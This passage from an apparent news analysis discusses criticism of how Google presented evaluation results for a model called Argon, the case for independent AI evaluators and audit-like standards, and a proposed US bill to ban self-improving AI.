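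The selective comparisons that Mowshowitz criticised make the improvement even harder to judge. If Argon and the two older Gemini models were equally good, Argon would by chance beat a given one of them half the time, but it would beat at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. He also found many scores impossible to interpret. But his criticism is about presentation, and he still judged Argon relatively well aligned in everyday use.

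### Standards and independent evaluators

These problems are good reasons to have the independent evaluators Pichai wanted. An evaluator could choose the comparisons before seeing the results and decide how much to publish. It could also check the index behind Google's claim about AI research and repeat the measurement now that Carbon and Neon are out.

Pichai's comparison with accounting implies a demanding standard. The law requires large public companies to have their accounts audited, and auditors work to standards that the companies can't change. The White House accord is voluntary, and so was the government's early access to Argon. Google did not publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on time, despite its earlier promises.

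Some politicians want to go well beyond standards. In September, the US congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. If the bill became law, Google would need a legal definition of self-improvement, and the loops Pichai described, in which agents and researchers build models together, might or might not meet it.
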